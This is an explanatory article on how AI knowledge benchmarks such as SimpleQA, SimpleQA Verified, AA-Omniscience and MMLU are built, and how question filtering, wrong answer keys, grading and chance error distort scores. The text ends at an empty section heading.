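# Measuring what AI agents know: benchmarks and their measurement errors

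## What it means to measure an agent's knowledge

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of factual questions, with stored answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. The system answers the questions, a grader compares its responses with the stored answers, and the developer publishes the result, most often as the percentage correct. This percentage only loosely measures how much the system knows, though people tend to treat the two as the same. Faulty questions and lucky guesses also affect the score, and a system can know a fact in one sense of "know" but not in another.

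Here, a model means a language model on its own, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and has then been trained further to answer questions. An agent is a model together with the tools, instructions and program loop that let it act over several steps, such as searching the web before answering. The harness is the software that gives the model those instructions and tools and limits the number of steps. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe it as information that a model stores in its parameters during training and that question-answering can then extract.

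### From one question to a published score

SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in October 2024, is a convenient example because it has few steps. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), illustrates the grading with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer key, which is the set of stored answers, lists Wout Weghorst. A paid trainer browsed the web and wrote each question and its answer, then a second trainer answered the question without seeing the first one's work. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

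The harness places the question in a prompt, and the model generates a response. The grader, here another language model with its own instructions, compares the response with the answer key and grades it correct, incorrect, or not attempted. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and so is a longer reply that adds the minutes of the goals. A reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it hedges about van Dijk, because the extra name contradicts the key. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

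The program repeats this for 4,326 questions and counts the grades. Each correct answer adds about 0.02 percentage points to the share correct. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly.

### How the tests developed

TriviaQA (2017) began as a reading test that paired trivia questions with documents containing the answers. Researchers later removed the documents to see what a model could answer without them. According to *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), early work credited a model with a fact if it correctly completed a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and later work asked the model questions directly, but researchers rarely defined the knowledge they were testing for. MMLU (2020) used multiple-choice exam questions from academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

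Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems score so close together that it no longer separates them well. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation. Age explained only part of the saturation, since the rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old but still 42.9% among those less than two years old.

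OpenAI said it built SimpleQA partly because models had saturated TriviaQA and Natural Questions (2019). It required most of the new questions to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. SimpleQA also graded "I don't know" separately from correct and incorrect answers. Successors such as SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience keep the short-answer format.

### Four readings of a correct answer

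Suppose a model correctly answers a question by naming Weghorst. The grade shows only that the model gave the right answer on that occasion. A reader may still take it to mean that the model would name Weghorst reliably, however the question was worded, or that the weights store the fact, even if the model cannot always produce it. The strongest interpretation is that the model can tell which facts it knows and which it would be guessing.

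An example from Gekhman and colleagues distinguishes all four. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

- The model put a probability of 0.76 on answering "BMW" and 0.012 on answering "Volvo", which the grader accepted as correct. About one attempt in eighty would therefore earn a correct grade. A benchmark that asked once and caught that attempt would record a success.
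- On repeated asking the model is plainly unreliable. It never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.
- The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether a candidate answer is right. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, above every wrong candidate, which suggests that the weights do hold the fact.
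- When the researchers showed the model candidate answers and measured how strongly it would label each one true, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both got 0.98. The model could not tell the right answer from the wrong one by that route.

A single graded answer is thus weak evidence for any reading beyond the first. It can also understate what the model knows, since most single attempts at this question would suggest that the model has no information about the bus.

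The gap between holding a fact and producing it dependably is not confined to small models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They built a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight responses to each question. The grade of a question is

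g = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses).

A fact counts as encoded if g exceeds one half on *at least one* of two prompts that reproduce the passage leading up to it. It counts as known only if g exceeds one half on *all* of four questions, two differently worded ones in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts by the first rule, but by the second they failed to recall 25–33% of facts when they had to answer without "thinking", the intermediate text that such models can generate before an answer. Both figures are fair descriptions of the same models. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise in training, so the encoding figure may not hold for more obscure material.

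The fourth reading concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. OpenAI measured it in two ways. It first asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. A perfectly calibrated model gets 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence right, but the 2024 models consistently overstated their confidence. OpenAI also asked each question 100 times and treated the frequency of an answer as the model's confidence in it. By that measure one model, o1-preview, came close to calibration.

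Frequency is a questionable measure of confidence, though. Gemma's "BMW" would appear in about three attempts out of four and look like a fairly confident belief. The philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street also object that the frequencies shift with sampling settings the user controls, such as temperature, which governs how randomly the model chooses words (reported in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field by Millière and Buckner, 2026). Changing a setting would then change the measured confidence without changing the model.

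### Whether any of this is knowledge

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared how language-model researchers use the word "know" with standard philosophical definitions, and found inconsistencies and gaps. They also asked 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists which definition they prefer and whether language models can know anything. Three broad positions matter for measurement.

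On a behavioural reading, an agent knows something if it dependably answers correctly. This reading draws on reliabilism, a family of theories that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, explain knowledge or justification by the reliability of the process behind a belief. Reliabilism appeals partly because one can define reliability without already assuming notions such as evidence or knowledge. Marchal and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that a system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it can reliably track it. The best argument for this position is that someone who relies on an answer about a drug dose is exposed to the rate of wrong answers, whatever theory of the model's inner life is correct. The position's weakness is that a process is reliable over some range of cases, and someone has to choose the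 range. The model in the Oasis example, for instance, is reliable in one direction and useless in the other.

Other philosophers think knowledge requires an inner state that tracks the truth, because the same output can have very different causes. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and that would pass a test of behaviour alone. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not lookup tables. But a model can still answer correctly without tracking the truth, for instance by exploiting a statistical pattern that happens to go with correct answers. An inner state that tracks the truth would explain why success should carry over to questions nobody has asked yet.

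Millière and Buckner set out four conditions from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate and coherent, so that the model does not represent both a claim and its denial as true. One decoding method should work across subjects (uniformity), and the model must use the representation in producing its output. Current methods do not meet this standard. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negations of the statements the probes had learned from, the probes did worse than chance, which suggests that they had picked up something that merely correlates with truth.

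The Volvo case also seems problematic under these conditions. The probe found the right answer, but whatever it found did not steer the model's response, so the condition of use may not be met. Budding (2025) is more optimistic about inner structure, arguing in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it.

Sceptics think both camps skip an earlier question, which is whether a language model evaluates claims at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that judgement involves evaluating a claim, whereas a language model only draws a plausible continuation from a probability distribution. It produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. A larger model estimates the distribution better, which makes its text more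 fluent and often more accurate, but in their view it still doesn't evaluate claims.

Reynolds (2026) gives perhaps the most persuasive example on this question in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, though he does not deny that a model's words can have meaning. If a calibrated laboratory instrument reports "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead," then logs, reference standards and later checks can expose an error. If a model working from text alone produces the same sentence because such numbers fit that kind of document, those checks had no part in producing it. The sentence may be true in both cases, but only the instrument's reading is produced in a way that lets the facts correct it.

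In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that frequent correct answers may justify saying a chatbot has knowledge. But he argues that the chatbot does not base its own conversation on this knowledge, and that more data and training will not fix this disconnect.

The probe results fit poorly with the strongest sceptical claim, that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. If the activations carried no relevant difference, a classifier could not use them to rank right answers above wrong ones. Millière and Buckner also warn that training a system to predict text does not show that prediction is all it does. Neither objection refutes the point about checking, which also leads to testable predictions. Reynolds expects adding a record search to help mainly where the system lacked access to records, and running code to help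 where a failed test can expose the error. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect less from such additions, which they think make a system more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

A benchmark grades text, so its score is direct evidence only for claims about knowledge in the behavioural sense. It supports claims about the other two senses only when combined with evidence about what happens inside the model or how it checks its answers.

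### Validity, bias and chance

A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure, such as medical knowledge or the ability to recall facts without help. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In SimpleQA, the phenomenon is factual accuracy, the task is answering short questions, and one metric is the share of questions answered correctly. Validity can fail if the task represents the phenomenon poorly or the metric scores the task poorly. On the first point, OpenAI, which created SimpleQA, left open whether accuracy in short answers correlates with accuracy in long responses containing many facts.

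Comparisons between agents can be confounded by factors other than knowledge that differ between them and affect their scores. Output format is a common confounder. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% require specific formats, which can themselves be hard for a model to produce. Agents also differ in their willingness to guess. OpenAI found that o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini, so a difference in the share of questions they answered correctly would partly reflect willingness to guess.

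The sources of error fit into one line:

observed score = quantity of interest + bias + chance error

Bias is error that pushes the score in one direction. Chance error comes from which questions happened to be sampled and which of its possible responses the model happened to give. The standard error is the typical size of chance error, measured as the distance between a score and its long-run average.

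Adding questions reduces chance error because good and bad luck tend to cancel. Over *n* independent questions, the total chance error grows in proportion to √*n*, so dividing by *n* to get a percentage leaves an error proportional to 1/√*n*. Adding questions doesn't reduce bias, because if each question contributes an average error of *b*, the total is *nb*, and dividing by *n* gives *b*.

If a model scores 40% on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and the questions are treated as independent draws, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 4,326), or about 0.7 percentage points. Four times as many questions would halve it. But OpenAI estimated from a third trainer's answers that about 3% of the questions are faulty, because they are ambiguous or their sources conflict. A flawless agent could lose up to three points to them, and more questions written the same way would be faulty at the same rate. Only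 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and in their usual form these methods account only for sampling error.

The first term on the right also requires a decision about which questions the measurement should cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for explicit statistical models of benchmark results. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. If only the fixed set matters, the choice of questions adds no chance error, and only the variation between responses remains. Most readers care about the wider population, in which case the choice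 of questions adds chance error too.

Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that because users care about a capability rather than any particular test, combining many separate benchmarks should improve the estimate even when each has problems. Averaging reduces errors that differ from test to test, but if every test rewards the same confounder, such as skill with multiple-choice questions, its effect remains.

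## How the questions are chosen

Nobody can draw a random sample of all facts, because no list of them exists. Instead, test makers collect candidate questions and then discard many of them, and both steps affect the score. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience describe these choices in enough detail to follow them closely.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

SimpleQA Verified is a shortened and corrected version of SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules for the original questions. Each question needed a single answer, so the trainers who wrote them asked "which city" instead of "where", and the answer could not change over time. A web page had to support the answer, and the question had to be answerable by the end of 2023. The trainer also read answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only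 if at least one was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let through slightly easier questions and made the test more informative about small models.

A trainer who found a good source of hard questions had an incentive to keep using it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 questions in the original SimpleQA, 2.7% of the test, were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A model that had learned those dates could gain up to 2.7 points from one narrow topic. By comparison, the scores of GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier model o3 differ by 0.4 points on the SimpleQA Verified benchmark.

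Haas and colleagues at Google cut the question set in stages and reported the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each one. They used the F1 score, a kind of average of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those the model attempted. Gemini attempted 98.9% of the final questions, so its F1 score is almost the same as its percentage correct.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro (F1) |
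|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Near-duplicates in meaning removed | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Near-duplicates in wording removed | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Publishers' restrictions respected | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Answer types and topics balanced | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicting sources, non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Conflicting sources, numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
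| Acceptable ranges added to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The rule that removed the most questions allowed only one per source page. When several questions shared a page, the team kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. If there was none, it picked one at random.

To find near-duplicates, the team compared questions by meaning and then by the distinctive words they shared, again preferring to keep the hard ones. For example, they kept a question about the municipality of Tipacoque and removed similar ones about Motavita and Turbo. Removing the near-duplicates barely changed Gemini's score, so the repetition had neither helped nor hurt this model much.

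Another 809 questions were removed because their sources belonged to publishers that restrict how AI developers may use their sites. Although the reason was unrelated to measurement, the removal changed what the test covers, because an obscure fact may appear on only a few sites.

Balancing the set removed 637 more questions. Dates were the answer to 32.8% of SimpleQA's questions, and they make up 22% of the final set's answers according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. When choosing which questions to drop within a category, the team dropped the easier ones.

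The repairs to doubtful answers then raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 58.4. That left better models less room to improve, so the team removed 73 questions that all three filter models had answered correctly. The score fell back to 55.6. If F1 is treated as a plain percentage, Gemini had about 627 correct answers before the removal and 556 after, so it had answered about 71 of the 73 removed questions correctly.

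The first and last scores, 55.1 and 55.6, are close because the repairs made the test easier and the filtering made it harder by nearly the same amount. Haas and colleagues found that the two effects also roughly cancelled out on average across the 13 models they tested.

### Questions written by an agent

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, wanted a knowledge test closer to professional work than to trivia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science with engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. The company's announcement of *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides the topics into 89 sub-topics, such as taxation and Python data libraries.

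An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people reviewed them. The agent started from authoritative sources, such as a software project's documentation, and used the latest version where possible. It turned facts from these sources into questions with short, exact answers, and revised or discarded questions that failed its checks.

One check was for ambiguity. The agent drafted "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many possible answers, so it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a given copper price. Another check was for questions about the source instead of the subject, such as when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

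The agent also tried each question on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. Jackson and colleagues describe this step without naming the models or the cut-off, so readers cannot tell which models the filter put at a disadvantage. They do acknowledge a related risk that questions in GPT-5's style may suit other models in the GPT-5 family.

Using an agent makes it easy to add topics and refresh old ones, but one model's tendencies can then affect thousands of questions, much as one trainer's interest in Colombian municipalities affected SimpleQA.

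### What filtering by difficulty does to a score

Suppose models A and B can each correctly answer a random 60% of 1,000 questions, independently of each other, and the test maker keeps only the 400 that A missed. A now scores 0%, while B can answer about 240 of the 400 and still scores about 60%. The test ranks B far ahead, even though the two models are equally accurate on the original 1,000 questions.

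Real models are trained on similar text and tend to miss the same questions. If B answered only 120 of the 400 correctly, its score would be 30%, half its true rate, and A's would still be 0%. Filtering therefore lowers most models' scores, and the filter model's the most.

If the test maker publishes what it discarded, a reader can undo the distortion:

score on all candidates = (1 − *W*) × score on kept questions + *W* × score on removed questions

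*W* is the share of questions removed. For A, this gives 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 100% = 60%. Nobody can recover the 60% from the published result without the score on the removed questions.

Even a perfect correction would recover only the score on the candidate questions, and trainers had already selected SimpleQA's candidates for being hard for OpenAI's models. Gemini's 55.6 measures its performance on the questions that remained after two rounds of filtering, so it is not the share of facts that Gemini knows or the share of users' factual questions that it would answer correctly.

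SimpleQA Verified used a much milder filter than the one in the example, but its results fit the same pattern. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 lower and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 lower. GPT-4o was one of the filter models, and the two Claude models are successors to another filter model. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used in the filtering, scored 2.9 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore went from 2.6 points ahead of o4-mini to 4.7 points behind it.

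The filter may not be the only cause, because the topics and answer keys changed too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues had worried about the same problem in the original SimpleQA, and used Anthropic's Claude models as a check. If the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, Claude should have done well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, but it declined to answer 35% of them, while GPT-4o declined 1%. Of the questions each attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. A model probably declines the questions it is least likely to get right, so neither comparison shows whether the filter favoured Claude.

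Only a controlled comparison can isolate how helping to filter the questions affects a model's own score. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) used stored answers from many models to simulate panels of randomly chosen filter models. The panels followed rules from real benchmarks, such as removing a question if more than half the panel answers it correctly. Li then compared a model's score on the questions kept when it was on the panel with its score on those kept when an outside model took its place.

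A model's vote matters only when the other models' votes leave a question right at the cut-off. In that case, the question stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model solves it. The model's vote can therefore never raise its score, provided the answers used for voting are also the ones scored.

With eight models on the panel, a model's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 points on BigCodeBench, a programming test, and by 6.48 points on MMLU. Larger panels reduced the drop to 0.39 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and to 1.03 points with 64 models on MMLU.

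Part of this penalty comes from the particular answers used in the vote, which may have been wrong by chance. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, so Li had the panel vote on one format and scored its members on the other. The penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24. Asking a filter model the same question again, or rewording it, would therefore recover some of the loss but probably not all.

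Models related to the filter models also lose points, but fewer. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, the family's other models lost 0.66 points relative to comparable models from other families.

Li also looked at the filter behind MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose developers removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Stored answers were available for five of the eight. On the MMLU questions that remained, these five scored on average 1.68 points lower than models of similar overall accuracy that were not used in the filtering. The differences ranged from 5.36 points lower for Llama-2-13b to slightly higher for Yi-6B. The developers also reviewed the questions after filtering them, and Li could not separate the effect of the review from that of the filter.

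Filtering changed the order of the stronger models very little. Among 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed places, no more than if questions had been removed at random. After adding models descended from the filter models, Li could establish 36 reversals. In every one, the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2, the family that accounted for four of the filter's eight votes. Difficulty filtering thus seems most likely to mislead when two models have similar scores and one is related to the filter models.

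More aggressive filtering does more damage. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the questions the classifiers usually got right. On one test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed with the choice of filter model, and almost every model fell several places when it was used as the filter.

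The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed. This follows from the method, since a model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and the filter model is marked wrong on all 30 and on 370 others. If the test maker keeps those 400 questions, the share with wrong answer keys rises from 3% to 7.5%.

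Test makers can reduce these problems by filtering questions with a large and varied panel of models. Li recommends that they also name the panel and state its filtering rule, and that anyone comparing models report results for panel members and their relatives separately. Test makers can also choose questions using some developers' models and rank only models from other developers. This removes the direct penalty, but ranked models that are related to those used for filtering may still be partly affected.

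### Why test makers filter anyway

Without filtering, tests soon stop being useful for comparing the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its composite index in September because models had saturated it.

CritPt v2 is a test of research-level physics with 70 problems. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped 30 of them from its index because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both also solve all 30 dropped problems, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of about 6 points.

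The wider gap is easier to see, but it adds no evidence, because the two models still differ by the same number of solved problems. The 30 easy problems had only made that difference a smaller share of the total. A test separates strong models better when its makers add new questions that only some of those models can answer. Removing easy questions helps by making room for the new ones and making the test cheaper to run.

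*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) gives another reason to remove easy questions. It assumes that models find a question easier if it has leaked into their training data or if they can exploit a flaw in it, so removing easy questions should also remove many bad ones. The argument is reasonable, but a question may also be easy because nearly every model has learned the fact, and removing it makes the models look more ignorant than they are.

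AA-Omniscience v1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, the company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had already made public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average on the benchmark's main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The median drop was only 0.6 points, so a minority of models must have fallen much further.

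No model had changed. Consider one that answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 100 that every model gets right. Once those 100 are gone, the model has 400 correct answers out of 900, or 44.4%, even though it answers every remaining question exactly as before. In general, if a model with accuracy *p* gets all the removed questions right, and they made up a share *k* of the test, its accuracy falls by

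*k*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *k*).

When *k* is 10%, a model that scored 50% loses 5.6 points and one that scored 80% loses 2.2. Weaker models lose more because the easy questions made up a larger share of their score. The actual changes in v1.1 did not follow this pattern exactly, because corrected and new questions also affected the scores.

When the questions change, old and new scores should therefore not be joined into one series unless the test maker runs old models on the new version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page includes such reruns and warns that the lower scores reflect the new dataset. On the same page, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. The best models at the original launch reached 39% on the old questions, so the test may soon need another round of filtering.

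### Which facts a test covers

A test can also mislead because its candidate questions came from too narrow a range of facts. Most SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in 2017–18. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Obscure facts separate strong models well, since all of them can answer questions about common ones. But few people need these facts, and a developer could raise its model's score by training on more encyclopedia pages without making the model more useful.

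AA-Omniscience covers fields chosen for their economic importance. This brings it closer to what users need, but a field's share of wages is only a rough guide to how many questions people ask about it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead collects tasks that people find easy and are surprised to see a leading model fail.

How much each field counts can matter as much as which fields the test includes. A model that gets 80% of law questions and 40% of health questions right averages 60% if both fields count equally. In a clinic where nine questions in ten are about health and the rest are about law, it would be right only 44% of the time. Jackson and colleagues found that the best model differed by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Someone choosing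 a model for one field should therefore look at the results for that field, provided it has enough questions to give a reliable figure.

Language is a larger gap. All the questions in the original AA-Omniscience were in English, and many of the sources came from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows Brazilian tax law, or that it can state in Swahili a fact it can state in English. Artificial Analysis tests 16 languages separately, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each, and does not include those results in its main index.

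SimpleQA excludes facts that change over time, so a question about a television character's partner must specify the season. This keeps the answer key valid for years, but it leaves out much of what people want to know, such as who currently runs a company or which version of a medical guideline applies. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so the test contains nothing about later events.

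AA-Omniscience favours recent information, and its questions specify a date or software version where necessary. Favouring recent information puts models with older training data at a disadvantage, which Jackson and colleagues consider fair because users benefit from up-to-date knowledge. The effect was small at launch, when fewer than 2% of the questions concerned facts first published in 2025. With so few of these questions, the original set could reveal little about how well a model knew facts from that year.

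## Wrong answer keys and wrong grades

Even a well-chosen question gives a false result if its stored answer is wrong or the grader misreads the response. Both are forms of misclassification, in which the test counts a right answer as wrong or a wrong answer as right. These mistakes rarely cancel out. A strong agent gives many more right answers than wrong ones, so more of its answers can be wrongly rejected than wrongly accepted.

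### What wrong keys do to a score

Let *a* be the agent's true accuracy and *e* the share of questions with a wrong key. On the questions with correct keys, the agent scores at its true rate, which contributes *a*(1 − *e*) to the total. On a question with a wrong key, a right answer earns nothing, and the agent gets credit only if it makes a mistake that matches the mistake in the key. If *c* is the chance that a wrong answer matches, then

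observed score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *a*)*c*

The formula assumes that wrong keys are equally common on easy and hard questions.

Suppose an agent answers 98% of questions correctly on a four-option test where 6% of the keys are wrong. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, the chance *c* that a mistake matches a wrong key is 1/3. Its score is 0.98 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.02 × 1/3, or 92.2%. The agent is wrong on 2% of questions but is marked wrong on nearly 8%.

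| True accuracy | Observed score | Points lost | Right answers among those counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 25.0% | 0 | 2% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 2.0 | 6% |
| 80% | 75.6% | 4.4 | 20% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 5.8 | 75% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 6.0 | 100% |

The loss grows with accuracy because a better agent has more right answers that can be marked wrong and fewer wrong answers that can be marked right by luck. Nearly every answer marked wrong is in fact wrong for the weaker agents, but for the agent at 98%, three in four of the answers marked wrong are right. A study of that agent's apparent mistakes would therefore mostly examine errors in the key.

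Wrong keys also shrink the gap between two agents' scores, here by 8%, and limit how high an agent can score by answering correctly. An agent that scored well above 94% on this test would probably have reproduced some of the wrong keys, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

### How common wrong keys are

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects to create MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Students had collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, and some errors are copying mistakes, such as listing C when the source gives B. Other questions are unclear or have no right option, so wrong answer keys account for only part of the 6.5%.

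Newer tests have similar problems. *MuseBench* (2026) tests how well models interpret works of art from audio and video clips. Two experts independently answered 320 of its questions, and a third reviewed the disagreements. The review changed 17 of the reference answers, or 5.3%.

The rates are higher for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions from academic experts that the organisers accepted only if leading models failed them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The rate for the whole exam could be quite different, because the reviewers picked questions that needed several steps of reasoning and the small sample gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

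Specialists who checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions found that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Such figures depend on the rule for calling an answer faulty. On a health-focused part of the exam, experts disputed 18% of the official answers under one rule and 25% under a rule that required only one expert to dissent. After researchers repaired the faulty questions and answers, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had been faulty.

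The exam's difficulty filter, which keeps wrong keys along with hard questions, probably explains part of the high error rate. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how strongly such filters concentrate wrong labels, using ImageNet, a large set of photographs for testing image classifiers. Human annotators have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so the wrong labels are known. Mislabelled images make up 11.1% of the validation set, but 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong. A filter that keeps only those 1,892 images therefore keeps about 21% of the mislabelled images and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

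Only 11% of the surviving images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which is what a builder of hard tests would want. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of surviving images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Text questions may not follow the same curve, but the mechanism is the same.

### Using models to find wrong keys

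MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and having experts check them all would be expensive. A cheaper method is to look for questions where strong models agree with one another but disagree with the answer key. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this in a December 2026 preprint, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

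On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of these keys as wrong. Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong keys among the other 35 questions and left six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 resolved questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

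One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key listed both as falling. All 12 models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP counts only what a country produces, and the purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount.

At least 63 of the 69 flagged keys were therefore wrong, so unanimous opposition is a very good sign of a bad key on this test. But the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected among the 5,406 questions, so the method missed 60% of them.

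If the method also caught only 40% of the wrong keys on questions that MMLU-Redux had not reviewed, the 29 it newly found would mean those questions have about 72. Adding the 85 already known gives a rough estimate of 157 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the 5,406 questions.

The method worked well partly because MMLU is now easy for leading models. When all 12 models oppose a key, either the key is wrong and they all know the right answer, or the key is right and they all make the same mistake. The first case occurs on about 1.2% of MMLU questions, by the estimate above, and the second occurred on at most 6 of the 5,406 questions, or 0.1%. On a harder test where all the models made the same mistake on 5% of questions, unanimous opposition would mean the key was wrong only about one time in five.

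*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied a looser version of the method to statistics exams, with less clear-cut results. The researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among 25 questions in a high-school exam and none in two other exams. Most of the other flagged questions were simply difficult, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

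### Why models agree on wrong answers

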